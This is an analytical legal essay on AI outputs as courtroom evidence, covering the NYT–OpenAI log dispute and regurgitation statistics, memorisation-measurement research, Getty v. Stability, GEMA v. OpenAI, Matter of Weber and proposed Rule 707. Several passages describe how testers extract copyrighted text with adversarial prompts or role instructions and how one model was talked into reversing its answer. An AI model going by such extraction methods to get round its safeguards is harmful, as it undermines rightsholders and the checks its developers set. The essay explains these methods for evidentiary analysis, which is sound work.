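Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs the loss of electronic evidence. It applies only if a party should have kept the information for a lawsuit, lost it by failing to take reasonable steps to preserve it, and cannot restore or replace it. If the loss harms the other side, the court may order measures "no greater than necessary" to repair the harm. The harshest measures are available only if the court finds that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the information. The court may then presume that the lost material was unfavourable to that party, tell the jury to presume so, or decide the case against that party.

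The rule fits some of the alleged losses better than others. Compressed conversations may not be lost, since OpenAI planned to draw the sample of 20 million by retrieving and decompressing old records. Conversations that users deleted are harder to replace. OpenAI can offer the 88 million older ones, but the publishers say these contain no examples of ChatGPT using web pages to answer a question, which is one of the practices they are suing over.

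Intent will probably be the hardest point to prove, because a company that erases chats at its users' request has an innocent explanation. The publishers reply that OpenAI kept deleting chats while telling the court that it could not pick out their articles, even though it had the tools to do so. They need to show only that intent was more likely than not, under *Hoffer v. Tellone*, a 2025 decision of the federal appeals court for New York.

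For deletions after 13 May 2025, the publishers can also use Rule 37(b), which allows sanctions for disobeying a court order and does not require proof that OpenAI intended to deprive them of evidence. They want Stein to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations and to find that the logs show, or would have shown, "substantial and systematic" regurgitation and use of their articles. They also want the jury to be told of these findings, and they want to recover their legal costs.

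If the publishers prove that OpenAI broke the order, barring it from relying on the sample would be proportionate. The publishers' proposed finding goes much further and would have the court declare regurgitation common, even though, according to OpenAI, their own experts found it extremely rare. Their argument is stronger for answers based on web pages, because they say the replacements left too few of those conversations in the sample.

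### What 24 in 20 million means

On 4 September 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft and the publishers each asked Stein to rule without a trial. The measurements below come from OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), so the findings of the publishers' experts are given as OpenAI describes them.

| Tester | Material | Result, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
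| OpenAI's expert | 20 million ChatGPT conversations | 24 verbatim regurgitations |
| OpenAI's expert | Over 68,000 outputs about 710 randomly chosen articles | None |
| OpenAI's expert | Over 9,400 adversarial prompts about 19 articles | 2.3% of the articles' content on average |
| Experts for the Times, the Daily News group and Ziff Davis | Over 250 million prompts, with non-public models and special API settings | Parts of under 2.6% of those publishers' works, and on average under 4.4% of each affected work |

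Dividing 24 by 20 million gives 0.00012%, or one conversation in about 833,000. If the same rate held across ten billion conversations, the expected number would be:

(24 / 20,000,000) × 10,000,000,000 = 12,000

The count of 24 is subject to chance, with a 95% confidence interval of about 15 to 36, or 7,700 to 17,900 in ten billion. Regurgitation is therefore extremely rare but has probably happened thousands of times, so OpenAI can truthfully emphasize the first point and the publishers the second. The rate is relevant to whether ChatGPT competes with the publishers' newspapers, but for a claim that a particular output infringed copyright, one real user's conversation is better evidence than anything in Exhibit J.

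According to OpenAI, the longest copied passage that any of the experts found in these searches was 43 words, far shorter than those in Exhibit J. Some passages may be little more than quotations that any newspaper might have printed. The 12,000 figure should therefore not be read as a count of stolen articles.

Most of the 20 million conversations had nothing to do with news, which lowers the rate. If the publishers really conceded that more than 99.99% were unrelated to their claims, fewer than 2,000 were related, and 24 out of 2,000 is 1.2%. This is only a rough illustration, because the concession came before anyone had searched the sample. But it suggests the rate may be thousands of times higher among people who ask about these publishers' articles than among all users.

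OpenAI says that the publishers' experts found "similarly minute" rates, from 0.00011% for the Times and the Daily News group down to 0.000002% for The Intercept. These cannot all be shares of the same 20 million conversations, because the lowest would amount to 0.4 of a conversation. The Intercept's expert must have used a larger set or counted something else. The experts may also have searched for different publishers' articles, and an outlet with a small archive will have fewer matches.

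The older conversations also complicate the comparison. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* reports that the experts' opening reports identified 68 alleged regurgitations in 108 million conversations, presumably the 20 million newer ones plus the 88 million older ones. If the 24 are among the 68, the older set contains only 44, or one in two million. That is less than half the rate in the newer sample, even though the older conversations came from before the filter. Different counting rules could explain the difference. Web browsing could too, since ChatGPT can copy from a page it has just opened without having memorised anything.

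Regurgitation would probably still be rare if the missing logs were included. Suppose that OpenAI replaced two million conversations, and that regurgitation was ten times as common in the originals as in the rest of the sample. The overall rate would nearly double, to about one in 440,000. For it to reach one in 10,000, the two million originals would have had to contain almost 2,000 instances, a rate more than 800 times that of the rest. This calculation does not cover the billions of chats that OpenAI allegedly erased before anyone drew the sample.

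Redactions may have had a larger effect. If the software blacks out a name in the middle of a 43-word match, it splits the match into two shorter ones, and a search may count neither. The publishers say that even the January version hid some of their names and web addresses. An expert could measure the effect by applying the same redactions to conversations with known copied passages and checking how many of those passages the search still finds.

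The publishers' own September brief is mainly about what went into the models. PPC Land reports that it covers 10.8 million articles and that the publishers seek judgment on copying at several stages, but press their claims about outputs only against Microsoft. They consider the output claims against OpenAI unready for decision until the court rules on sanctions. In October OpenAI repeated the figure of 24 in its opposition to their motion, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). In their reply to OpenAI's own motion, the publishers argue that the defendants have to disprove harm to the market for news, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). Stein had not ruled by 11 November, when Hendrix's *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (2026) reported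 that the judge had accepted 56 briefs from outside groups.

### What zero in 68,000 allows

An expert who finds nothing in 68,000 outputs has not proved that the rate is zero. The 95% upper limit is the rate p at which the chance of n failures in a row falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

With n = 68,000, the limit is about 0.0044%, or one in 22,700. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three.

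The limit is 37 times as high as the 0.00012% rate in the logs, so the test could not have detected a rate that low. At that rate, 68,000 outputs would contain only 0.08 regurgitations on average. Every prompt in the test was about one of the publishers' articles, while ordinary users mostly ask about other things, so multiplying the limit by ten billion conversations does not justify the claim that ChatGPT may have regurgitated 440,000 times.

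The 68,000 outputs are also less informative than they look because they cover only 710 articles, with about 96 outputs for each. If a model has not memorised an article, asking about it another 95 times adds very little. Treating each article as one trial gives a more cautious upper limit of 3/710, or 0.42%. At that rate, the model might still recite up to about 46,000 of the 10.8 million articles under the same kind of prompting.

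Random selection also favours old and obscure articles. OpenAI says that two-thirds of the Times articles in the case date from before 1981, including a 1941 list of sports results. A model is more likely to memorise text that appears many times in its training data, so it is more likely to memorise a famous investigation copied across dozens of websites than a list of sports results. OpenAI made a related point in January 2024, when it said that the Times's examples seemed to come from old articles that had spread to other sites. The random sample is fair evidence about the average article in the case, but a poor guide to the articles that readers are most likely to request.

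### What determined testers could force out

An adversarial prompt is designed to get around a model's training or safeguards. OpenAI's expert used such prompts on 19 articles, one from each news outlet, and obtained an average of 2.3% of their content. That average could reflect a sentence or two from every article, or 44% of one article and nothing from the other eighteen, which would matter a great deal to that article's owner.

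Nineteen articles are too few to reliably find rare cases of heavy memorisation. If the model could recite long passages from 1% of the archive's articles, a random sample of 19 would include none of them 83% of the time.

The publishers' experts ran a much larger test, using more than 250 million prompts to obtain parts of fewer than 2.6% of their clients' works. The Times alone is suing over 6,030,928 articles, and 2.6% of those would be about 157,000. OpenAI gives only an upper bound for the three publisher groups combined, so the actual number for the Times could be quite different.

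OpenAI objects that the experts used models and settings unavailable in the consumer product, and that no ordinary user would go to that much effort. This is a good objection to using the results to estimate how often the model regurgitates articles in ordinary use. It is much less persuasive against using them to show what the model had memorised, because a special setting cannot make a model reproduce an article it has not stored.

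The company also compares the average of 4.4% per affected work with *Authors Guild v. Google*, the case about Google's searchable library of scanned books. The plaintiffs' researchers in that case extracted 16% of a book, and the appeals court still found fair use. But Google had designed its service to display scattered snippets and keep much of each book permanently out of view. A court can't tell from an average across many articles whether the model recited any of them in one usable piece, or whether another round of prompts would have produced more.

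### Measuring the chance that a model recites a passage

Older studies of memorisation usually gave a model the start of a passage, let it choose the most likely next word each time, and recorded whether the result matched the rest of the passage. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2025) replaced this yes-or-no test with a probability, so researchers can describe memorisation without searching for one dramatic example or sending millions of prompts.

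The method splits a passage from the training data into an opening and a continuation, commonly of 50 tokens each. A token is a word or word fragment. The researcher feeds the whole passage to the model and reads off the probability it gives to each correct token in the continuation. Multiplying them gives the chance that the model would produce the entire continuation exactly:

p(continuation) = p(token 1) × p(token 2) × ... × p(token 50)

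If the model gives each correct token a probability of 98.6%, the product is about 49%, so about half of all attempts should succeed. At 90% per token, the product is only 0.5%, and by the formula for repeated tries, a tester would need about 580 attempts to have a 95% chance of at least one success.

Even the lower figure is strong evidence of memorisation. If a model that had never seen the passage gave each correct token a 10% chance, it would produce all fifty with a probability of one in 10^50. A model can therefore have memorised a passage and still show it to very few users, so the publishers' evidence of copying is compatible with OpenAI's low rate.

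Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) applied the method to whole books in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They moved through each book in small steps and calculated the probability that a model would reproduce each passage. For Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, passages with at least a 50% chance of being reproduced covered 42% of the first *Harry Potter* novel, but only 0.13% of *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel. A lawyer could make the same model appear to copy extensively or hardly at all by choosing which of the two books to present as evidence.

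The method needs the model's probabilities. Anyone can calculate these for an open model, but companies seldom reveal them in full for a product like ChatGPT. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) therefore had to work from generated text. In tests from 2025, they recovered 76.8% of the first *Harry Potter* book near-verbatim from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3, without circumventing any safeguards. With adversarial prompting, Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 95.8% of it. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 needed many more attempts to get started and refused to continue after about 4%.

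The result for GPT-4.1 supports OpenAI's claim that its safeguards work, at least for that model on one very famous book. It does not show how much of the book GPT-4.1 had memorised, because a refusal hides what the model might otherwise have recited. OpenAI could measure that directly because it has access to its own models' probabilities. A neutral expert with the same access could take a random sample of the disputed articles, add the hundred from Exhibit J, and calculate the chance of the model reciting each passage with the filter off. This would not require the Times's consultant to reveal any failed prompts.

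## Test outputs before European judges: Getty Images v. Stability AI and GEMA v. OpenAI

In November 2025 two European courts ruled, a week apart, on outputs that claimants' lawyers had obtained by testing a model. In London, the photo agency Getty Images had to show that an image generator put Getty's watermarks on pictures. In Munich, the music rights society GEMA had to show that OpenAI's models contained the lyrics of nine German songs. Neither claimant measured how often the models produced the watermarks or lyrics. GEMA won with a few chats, while the English judge dismissed most of Getty's experiments.

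### What Getty had to prove

Stable Diffusion, an image generator from the British company Stability AI, starts from random noise and removes it step by step to produce a picture that fits the user's prompt. Getty puts a grey watermark on the photographs on its websites, including iStock, and removes it only for paying customers. Stability trained the model on some of these photographs, and some of the model's images carried a distorted Getty or iStock watermark. Experts on both sides agreed that the model had learned the watermarks from its training images.

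Getty dropped its main copyright claims during the trial in June 2025 but kept a trade mark claim over the watermarks. In the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), Mrs Justice Joanna Smith recorded that both sides accepted Getty had to show that each version of the model had probably generated at least one image with each watermark in the UK. Stability did not argue that a few instances were too trivial to matter, so a single image could be enough. Each version needed its own proof because Stability had used different training data and filters.

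Getty's solicitor had generated such images in the UK herself. But both sides accepted that her results helped only if her prompts resembled those of real users, and Stability argued that they did not.

### How English courts treat experiments

English patent litigation has a set procedure for experiments conducted for a lawsuit, and the *Getty* parties followed the same pattern. A party serves a notice stating the fact it wants to prove and fully describing the experiment. The opponent says whether it admits that fact and can ask to watch the experiment repeated. If the fact remains in dispute, the party needs the court's permission to rely on the experiment. Getty and Stability exchanged notices in December 2024 and replies in January, Stability added further experiments in March, and the court let both sides rely on their experiments.

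An opponent therefore learns the prompts and the model version well before trial. English law also protects failed tests less than *Tremblay* did. In *Mayne Pharma v. Debiopharm* (2006), a patent judge held that a party who relies on an experiment gives up privilege over the preliminary runs that led to it. Getty's expert, Hany Farid, accepted in cross-examination that 2,600 attempts on the two newest versions, SD XL and 1.6, had failed to produce a watermark, even with prompts designed to produce one.

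### Which prompts counted

Farid and the solicitor, Emma Varty, used four kinds of prompt.

| Prompt | Example | Smith's view |
|---|---|---|
| Caption copied from Getty's website | A long description of Barack Obama at a White House ceremony | No evidence that Stable Diffusion users did this |
| Caption reworded by ChatGPT | The same kind of scene in other words | Failed for the same reason |
| Invented caption in Getty's style | Harry Kane scoring on a stated date at a named stadium | No evidence that users copied this style |
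| Short prompt with "news photo" or "vector art" | "Vector art spaceship" | Representative of real use |

The experiments gave Getty 95 watermarked images from versions 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 2.0 and 2.1. Only 17 came from prompts with "news photo" or "vector art". Varty admitted that she had been interested only in getting watermarks and would have kept using a prompt that made ugly or absurd pictures as long as they had watermarks. Stability's expert, Thomas Brox, called the experiments valid as "a proof of existence", meaning they showed that some prompts produce watermarks. Neither expert thought the experiments showed how likely a watermark was.

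Getty tried to prove that people paste its captions into image generators. It analysed 470,000 prompts from users of its own generator and found 690 that shared at least five words with a Getty caption, or about 15 in 10,000. Stability took a random sample of 10,000 prompts from its own users and found one match, "a flower in the middle of the desert", which anybody might write. Getty's witness conceded that the two groups of users behaved differently. Getty's lawyers objected that 10,000 prompts were too few, but Smith rejected the objection because they had agreed to the sampling method and chosen the dates.

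Smith accepted the prompts "vector art" and "news photo" because real users had typed them. One user had asked for vector art in August 2022 and posted the results on Reddit, complaining of iStock watermarks. Another had used "news photo" to generate an image of Donald Trump in a jail cell, which had a Getty watermark. The Trump image came from version 1.5, which was not part of the case, but Smith relied on it as evidence that people use the phrase. Getty's experiments showed how the disputed versions responded to the same phrase. From the Trump image and the experiments together, she inferred that at least one UK user of those versions had probably seen a watermark. This is a sensible way to use a lawyer's tests, because the evidence that the prompt is realistic comes from someone outside the lawsuit.

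### Images from real users

Getty also presented a collection of watermarked images that members of the public had generated. The full prompt was known for only eight, and Getty could name the model version for only six. The most useful ones came from version 2.1 and had ordinary prompts, such as a request for a photo of two girls hugging. Nothing showed that any had been generated in the UK, but Smith accepted them because nobody had suggested that the model works differently there.

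The judge was stricter about which version had made an image. A picture of a steampunk musician, supposedly from SD XL, dated from 4 March 2023, but Stability did not release any form of SD XL until 13 April. The picture had come from an internal chat during development, so she held that it proved nothing about the weights Stability later released. She also refused to attribute an image to Stable Diffusion when the person who sent it to Getty had complained about three different generators. Nobody could ask the sender about it because Getty had removed the names of the people who wrote to it.

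| Version | Getty watermark seen by a UK user | iStock watermark seen by a UK user |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4 | Proved | Proved |
| 2.0 and 2.1 | Proved | Not proved |
| SD XL and 1.6 | Not proved | Not proved |

Stability had made the first row easier by conceding that watermarks were "non-trivial" in the earliest versions.

### The newest versions and the images nobody examined

A separate set of Getty's tests produced four watermarked images from the newest versions, one from SD XL and three from 1.6. Smith gave them no weight, because three came from copied or reworded captions and the fourth from a prompt containing Getty's name. She also noted that Stability had worked to filter watermarked pictures out of the training data and that Reddit users had not complained about these versions. She inferred that the filtering had been good enough to prevent watermarks in ordinary use.

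That inference seems too strong. By the rule of three, finding no watermarks in 2,600 attempts is compatible with a rate of up to about one in 870 for that kind of prompt, and users might never report a rare fault. Getty needed only one watermarked image. If one ordinary image in a million carried a watermark and UK users generated ten million images, we would expect ten with watermarks, and the chance of none would be about one in 22,000.

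Getty could not win on that argument because it had offered no evidence of the rate and expressly made no case about likelihood. It could have measured the rate using the more than 243 million images that users had generated on Stability's DreamStudio website. Stability said that transferring them would take 472 hours and that storing them would be very expensive, and Getty agreed not to ask for them. If watermarks appeared once in about 330,000 images, a random sample of one million images from the right version would have had a 95% chance of including at least one. Smith held that Getty had chosen not to use the DreamStudio images and could not complain about the result.

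Mishcon de Reya summarise the outcome as "limited" and "historic" trade mark infringement. Getty's remaining copyright claim failed because the model's weights were not infringing copies, as Faegre Drinker's *First Major Judgment on How UK Copyright Law Applies to Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains. In December 2025 Smith gave Getty permission to appeal on that point, which does not affect her findings about the experiments. Getty had not argued that the weights stored its photographs, so she did not have to decide the question the Munich court faced, whether an output can prove that a model contains a work.

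### Nine songs and a few simple questions

GEMA's case concerned nine well-known songs, including "Atemlos", "Männer" and "Über den Wolken". OpenAI did not dispute that it had trained its models on the lyrics. According to the Munich Regional Court's judgment, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (LG München I, 2025), GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT for the words of each song. In some chats they asked for the chorus, then the first and second verses. They submitted a screenshot of one conversation per song and later added more chats, some of which began with a request for guitar chords.

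The lawyers used GPT-4 in some chats and custom versions of ChatGPT based on GPT-4o in others. They had instructed the custom versions to act as an expert who knew all song lyrics and could reproduce them correctly and in full. ChatGPT did not search the web in any of the chats over which GEMA sued, so it could not have copied the lyrics from a page it had just opened.

OpenAI objected that GEMA had provoked the replies by trying its prompts several times and assigning the expert role. It added that nearly all the replies were hallucinations rather than faithful copies. Many did contain invented lines. For "36 Grad", the 25-word chorus was exact but the verse was made up. For "Männer", only the first four lines (15 words) matched.

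OpenAI submitted a riddle to show that a user can make a model produce almost anything. The riddle gave the model thirteen small tasks, such as naming the opposite of a word or multiplying six by six, and told it to join the answers. The result contained lines from two of the songs. The judges thought this example helped GEMA, because OpenAI's riddle had supplied the lyrics piece by piece, while GEMA had only asked for them.

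The court held that where the training data are known, comparing them with the output can prove memorisation if the prompts are simple and the matching text is long enough. It ruled out coincidence because of the length and complexity of the lyrics. Under the German rule of free conviction, the judges could reach this view by comparing the texts themselves. GEMA had argued that the court should presume that a system which returns its training text has stored it, but the judges were convinced without relying on that presumption.

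The judges did not calculate the odds of a coincidence or ask how many times GEMA's lawyers had tried. According to the judgment, developers can use OpenAI's API to request the probabilities a model assigned to its words. High probabilities throughout a chorus would have given GEMA more technical evidence for its case.

### Whether the user caused the output

OpenAI's other defence was that the user makes the copy, because the prompt starts the process and determines the content. The judges disagreed because OpenAI had selected the lyrics as training data, trained the models and designed their architecture, while GEMA's open questions had not dictated any of the words. The court accepted that responsibility can shift to a user who provokes an output, but held that simple prompts do not shift it.

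This distinction is reasonable, although the expert role makes it less clear. The instruction contained no lyrics, so it could not have put them into the model. But it may have made ChatGPT more likely to reproduce them, which matters when assessing what ordinary users would see.

### What one long match proves

A short calculation shows why a few replies could settle the question of memorisation. Suppose a model that has never learned a song has a 50% chance of guessing each next word. This assumption favours the defence, though less so for a text like "Männer", which starts all four lines with the same word. The model's chance of guessing 25 words in a row is 0.5^25, or about one in 34 million. Suppose also that a model that has memorised the passage recites it in only 1% of attempts. The likelihood ratio is the chance of a match if the model memorised the passage, divided by the chance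 of a match if it did not.

| | 25 matching words | 15 matching words |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per try if memorised (assumed) | 1% | 1% |
| Chance per try if not memorised | 1 in 33.6 million | 1 in 32,768 |
| Likelihood ratio after one try | about 336,000 | about 328 |
| Likelihood ratio for at least one match in 1,000 tries | about 33,600 | about 33 |

Even if GEMA's lawyers had tried 1,000 times and shown only their best result, the longer match would be strong evidence of memorisation. The shorter match would be much weaker evidence, and its strength would depend on how many attempts they had made. The number of attempts mattered less in the Munich case because OpenAI admitted training on the lyrics and several of the other replies reproduced far more text.

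These ratios compare memorisation only with lucky guessing. If the model retrieved the lyrics from the web, or the user pasted them earlier in the conversation, a perfect match is just as likely without memorisation. The full conversation and the search setting are therefore more useful evidence than another dozen matching words.

The same match is almost no evidence of how often the model reproduces the lyrics. As with the lyrics in *Concord*, a court needs the number of tries to estimate the rate. If a lawyer keeps trying until the model outputs the chorus, the screenshot alone is equally likely whether the rate is 10% or 0.1% (a likelihood ratio of 1), so it gives a court no reason to prefer either. For the same reason, OpenAI's low rate of regurgitation in the *New York Times* logs does not contradict the Munich finding.

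### When a handful of outputs is enough

The two courts reached different results largely because the claimants had to prove different things. GEMA's central claim was about what the models contained, which a long match between an output and the original text can prove even if no customer would ever have typed the prompt. Getty had to prove that something had happened to a real user, so its prompts had to be realistic.

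The outputs Getty produced by using copied captions as prompts would probably have worked well in Munich as proof that Stable Diffusion had memorised the watermark, since a description of a White House ceremony does not mention a watermark. GEMA's questions would have been fairly persuasive in London, because people do ask chatbots for song lyrics. Justice Smith might still have wanted evidence that ordinary users first tell the chatbot to act as a lyrics expert.

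Even a genuine output from a real user cannot support a claim about a particular version of a model if nobody can tell which version produced it. Neither court could have used these tests to estimate how often the models produced the disputed outputs. Brox and Farid agreed that Getty's prompts probably overstated how common watermarks were, while Stability's test, which used 1,000 prompts from a public collection that may favour artists, probably understated it.

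The Munich court found OpenAI liable for damages but left the question of frequency for later, ordering the company to disclose how often and to what extent it had copied the lyrics in its models and outputs since ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) notes that the court dismissed a further claim that ChatGPT had violated the songwriters' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them. The European Audiovisual Observatory points out that the ruling covers only the nine songs. The ruling is not final, and Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the case as pending at Munich's Higher Regional Court, which could still disagree about what GEMA's screenshots prove.

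## A valuation checked with Copilot: Matter of Weber and proposed Rule 707

Getty and GEMA used outputs to prove something about the models that produced them, so it did not matter that some outputs were wrong. A party who offers a chatbot's answer as correct needs proof that it is reliable. A New York judge dealt with this problem in 2024, in a family dispute over a holiday property in the Bahamas.

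### The expert who could not recall his prompt

Michael Weber died in 2003 and left property in trust for his son Owen, with his sister Susan as trustee. The trust included a house on Cat Island, which Susan sold in 2022 for $485,000. Owen objected that she should have sold it years earlier and invested the money. Owen's expert, Charles Ranson, assumed a sale in 2004 that would have left $250,000 to invest, and estimated what that sum would have earned in the Vanguard Balanced Index Fund. He cross-checked his calculations with Microsoft's chatbot Copilot.

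In *In re Weber* (2024), the Surrogate's Court, Saratoga County, recorded that Ranson could not recall what he had typed into Copilot, name its sources, or explain how it reached its answer. Nobody could tell whether Copilot had confirmed his arithmetic or merely repeated an assumption from his prompt.

Judge Jonathan Schopf then asked Copilot on three court computers for the value of $250,000 invested in the same fund from 31 December 2004 through 31 January 2021. The growth rates below are calculated from the amounts.

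| Computer | Copilot's answer | Average growth implied |
|---|---|---|
| First | $949,070.97 | 8.65% a year |
| Second | $948,209.63 | 8.64% a year |
| Third | A little more than $951,000 | 8.66% a year |

The first answer also differed from Ranson's figure. Schopf acknowledged that the differences were not large, but wrote that "the fact there are variations at all" called Copilot's reliability into question.

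Schopf also asked Copilot whether it was reliable. The reply began "You bet" and recommended checking with experts on critical issues. When he asked whether its calculations were reliable enough for court, it replied that experts should verify them first. He concluded that Copilot's developers recognised the need for a trained person to supervise it. The advice is sensible, but it is poor evidence about Copilot's arithmetic, because if Copilot's replies need verifying, so do its replies about its own reliability.

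### What the judge held

New York courts apply the *Frye* test, which requires scientific evidence and expert testimony to rest on methods that the relevant field generally accepts. Ranson insisted that professionals in his field accept using Copilot to draft expert reports, but he could not name a publication that supported him. Schopf contrasted this with *People v. Wakefield*, a 2022 decision in which New York's highest court approved the use of DNA-analysis software. The trial court there had held a full hearing on the software's formulas and the peer-reviewed research behind it.

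Schopf held that lawyers must disclose the use of AI before they offer evidence it generated, and that this evidence should go through a *Frye* hearing. This had little effect on the result, because he had already found that Susan Weber had not breached her duties and that Ranson's figures were unreliable for other reasons. Ranson had calculated from a date more than three years before the trust acquired the house, ignored the proceeds of the actual sale, and skipped what he called the industry-standard analysis because it would have cost too much. The ruling on AI is therefore mainly guidance for later cases, and other New York courts are free to disagree with it.

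Read literally, the holding may not cover what Ranson did. The duty to disclose applies to evidence that AI "generated", which Schopf distinguished from "assistive" material that a person prepares with AI's help. An expert who does his own calculations and checks them with a chatbot seems to belong in the assistive group.

The variation that troubled Schopf was probably Copilot's least serious problem. An estimate that varies by 0.3% can still be useful if somebody has shown that it is close to the right value, but nobody had shown that here. If the fund had actually grown by 8% a year, for example, the correct value would have been about $862,000, and all three replies would have been roughly $87,000 too high, some thirty times the gap between the highest and the lowest. Identical replies could have been just as wrong. A spreadsheet based on the fund's published returns would have produced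 a figure that the trustee's lawyers could check line by line.

### Judge Newsom asks what words mean

Some judges have considered chatbots as a guide to the ordinary meaning of words, where there are no published returns to check the answer against. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024), the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, had to decide whether an insurer should cover a claim over an in-ground trampoline. The parties disputed whether installing it was "landscaping". The court ruled for the insurer on another ground, because the installer's insurance application had disclaimed work on recreational equipment.

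Judge Kevin Newsom agreed, but wrote separately to describe an experiment in which he and a clerk asked ChatGPT whether installing an in-ground trampoline was landscaping. The answer was yes, it could be. Google's Bard gave a more equivocal answer. Newsom conceded that lawyers and judges might shop among models or manipulate their questions to get the answer they wanted, and he recommended publishing every query and answer as a safeguard. Ranson could not have published his, and the plaintiffs in *Tremblay* fought to avoid disclosing theirs.

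That September, in *United States v. Deleon*, the Eleventh Circuit (2024) upheld a longer sentence for a robber on the ground that he had "physically restrained" a victim. Under the court's precedents, holding someone in place with a gun counted as physical restraint, even without contact. Newsom thought the precedents were wrong and asked ChatGPT and Claude for the ordinary meaning of the phrase. When he asked Claude again, he was surprised to get a slightly different answer.

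Newsom then asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the same question ten times each. He opened a new chat every time because he had asked Claude his second question in the same conversation as the first, and the earlier exchange might have influenced the reply. All thirty answers are in an appendix to his opinion. They varied in length, wording and examples, but he found a "common core" in them, that physical restraint requires tangible force, through bodily contact or some device. A clerk got much the same definition from OpenAI's developer interface at temperature zero.

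Newsom came to see the variation as an advantage. He reasoned that if someone asked every speaker of American English what the phrase means, the answers would also differ in their details, and whatever the answers had in common would be the ordinary meaning.

Readers can also use the appendix to check how far the models agree. They agreed about handcuffs, an easy example that few lawyers would need a chatbot's help with. But at least three of Claude's ten answers also list blocking someone's path as a form of physical restraint, and that requires neither contact nor a device. This could matter in a real case, because other appeals courts have applied the same sentencing rule to armed robbers who blocked a victim's path or the doors of a bank.

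### A hundred answers about a trampoline

Critics of this approach asked ChatGPT Newsom's trampoline question 100 times. It answered yes 68 times and no 18 times, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *LLM AIs as Tools for Empirical Textualism?*. In the other 14 replies, it said the work could be landscaping if certain conditions were met. At those rates, a lawyer who wanted a "no" would have an 86% chance of getting at least one in ten tries. Ten matching answers would not prove that a model is consistent, because a model that departs from its usual answer 26% of the time would still give that answer ten times in a row about 5% of the time.

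The critics also found ChatGPT easy to steer. They told it that its "yes" was incorrect, asked again, and got a "no".

They reject Newsom's comparison with a survey because, in their view, a hundred replies from one model amount to one opinion rather than data from many people. They prefer corpus linguistics, in which researchers examine how a word is used across a large collection of real texts.

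The effect of temperature supports their objection. As a simplification, suppose that each reply depended on a single random pick among "yes", "no" and "conditional", and that the critics' results came from a temperature of 1. The sampling formula then gives these shares at other temperatures:

| Answer | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 90% | 68% | 51% |
| No | 6% | 18% | 26% |
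| Conditional | 4% | 14% | 23% |

The 68% is a rate for one product under one set of conditions. It cannot be the share of English speakers who would apply the word "landscaping" to a trampoline, because changing the temperature can change the rate but not how people use the word.

The hundred answers still show that ChatGPT did not answer the trampoline question consistently, so a judge should not rely on any single reply. Differences in phrasing, like most of those in *Deleon*, are much less worrying. But agreement among models does not prove them right, since they may have learned the same mistake from similar training text.

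Whether variation in a chatbot's answers should disqualify it depends on the purpose of the evidence. If a consumer agency alleges that a chatbot misstates the return period in one conversation out of eleven, the agency has to measure that variation. Variation also doesn't prevent a customer from proving what one reply said. If a party offers a damages figure from a chatbot, the chatbot should be ruled out as a source when its answers vary more than the case can tolerate. Even if they vary less, the party still has to show that the figure is correct.

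### The gap Rule 707 was meant to fill

Ranson was a witness, so Susan Weber's lawyer could question him about Copilot. A party in federal court might try to avoid such questions by offering an AI tool's output without an expert. Rule 702, the reliability test for expert testimony, applies when an expert relies on AI. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) explains that the rule does not clearly apply when a party offers the output with a written certification, or through a witness who only "pressed the button" and does not know how the system works.

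In May 2025 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules recommended publishing a new Rule 707 to close this gap. The original draft required "machine-generated" evidence to meet the standards of Rule 702 if it would count as expert testimony when given by a witness. The draft exempted "simple scientific instruments".

After public comment, the committee produced a revised draft that refers to "artificial intelligence" and drops the exemption. The party offering the output would have to show that it:

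- will help the judge or jury;
- rests on sufficient facts or data;
- comes from reliable principles and methods;
- reflects a reliable application of them to the facts of the case.

This rule would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the output. In "exceptional circumstances", a court could accept other proof, such as validation tests that show a low error rate. The party offering the output would also have to give the opponent reasonable notice. The rule would not apply to facts that a court can accept without proof, such as distances from Google Maps.

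A note to the draft rule suggests that judges consider whether anyone has tested the system in similar circumstances, what records it keeps and deletes, whether its output can be reproduced or audited, and whether independent evaluators and the opposing party have access to it. If nobody can explain how the system reached a result, the court should usually exclude the output, though evidence of a low error rate could overcome that objection. Ranson's use of Copilot would do badly on almost every point. The note treats repeatability as only one consideration among several, which seems wiser than Schopf's suggestion that any variation is a warning sign.

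### The arguments for and against

The committee received 59 written comments by the February 2026 deadline. Three supported the original draft without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it.

The American College of Trial Lawyers' *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* gives the main argument for the rule, which is that AI outputs often function like expert testimony and should meet the same standard. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, told the committee that defenders were already seeing such evidence. She said that a plain copy of a phone's contents may not need an expert, but that this changes if someone uses an AI tool to identify patterns or infer relationships in the contents. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, added that a judge can currently admit such an analysis through a lay witness without applying Rule 702.

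The Department of Justice replied that the problem had not yet appeared in court and that judges could already require an expert. According to testimony in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Hearing* (2026), parties would be unlikely to offer such technical evidence without an expert. The American Bar Association considers the rule redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026).

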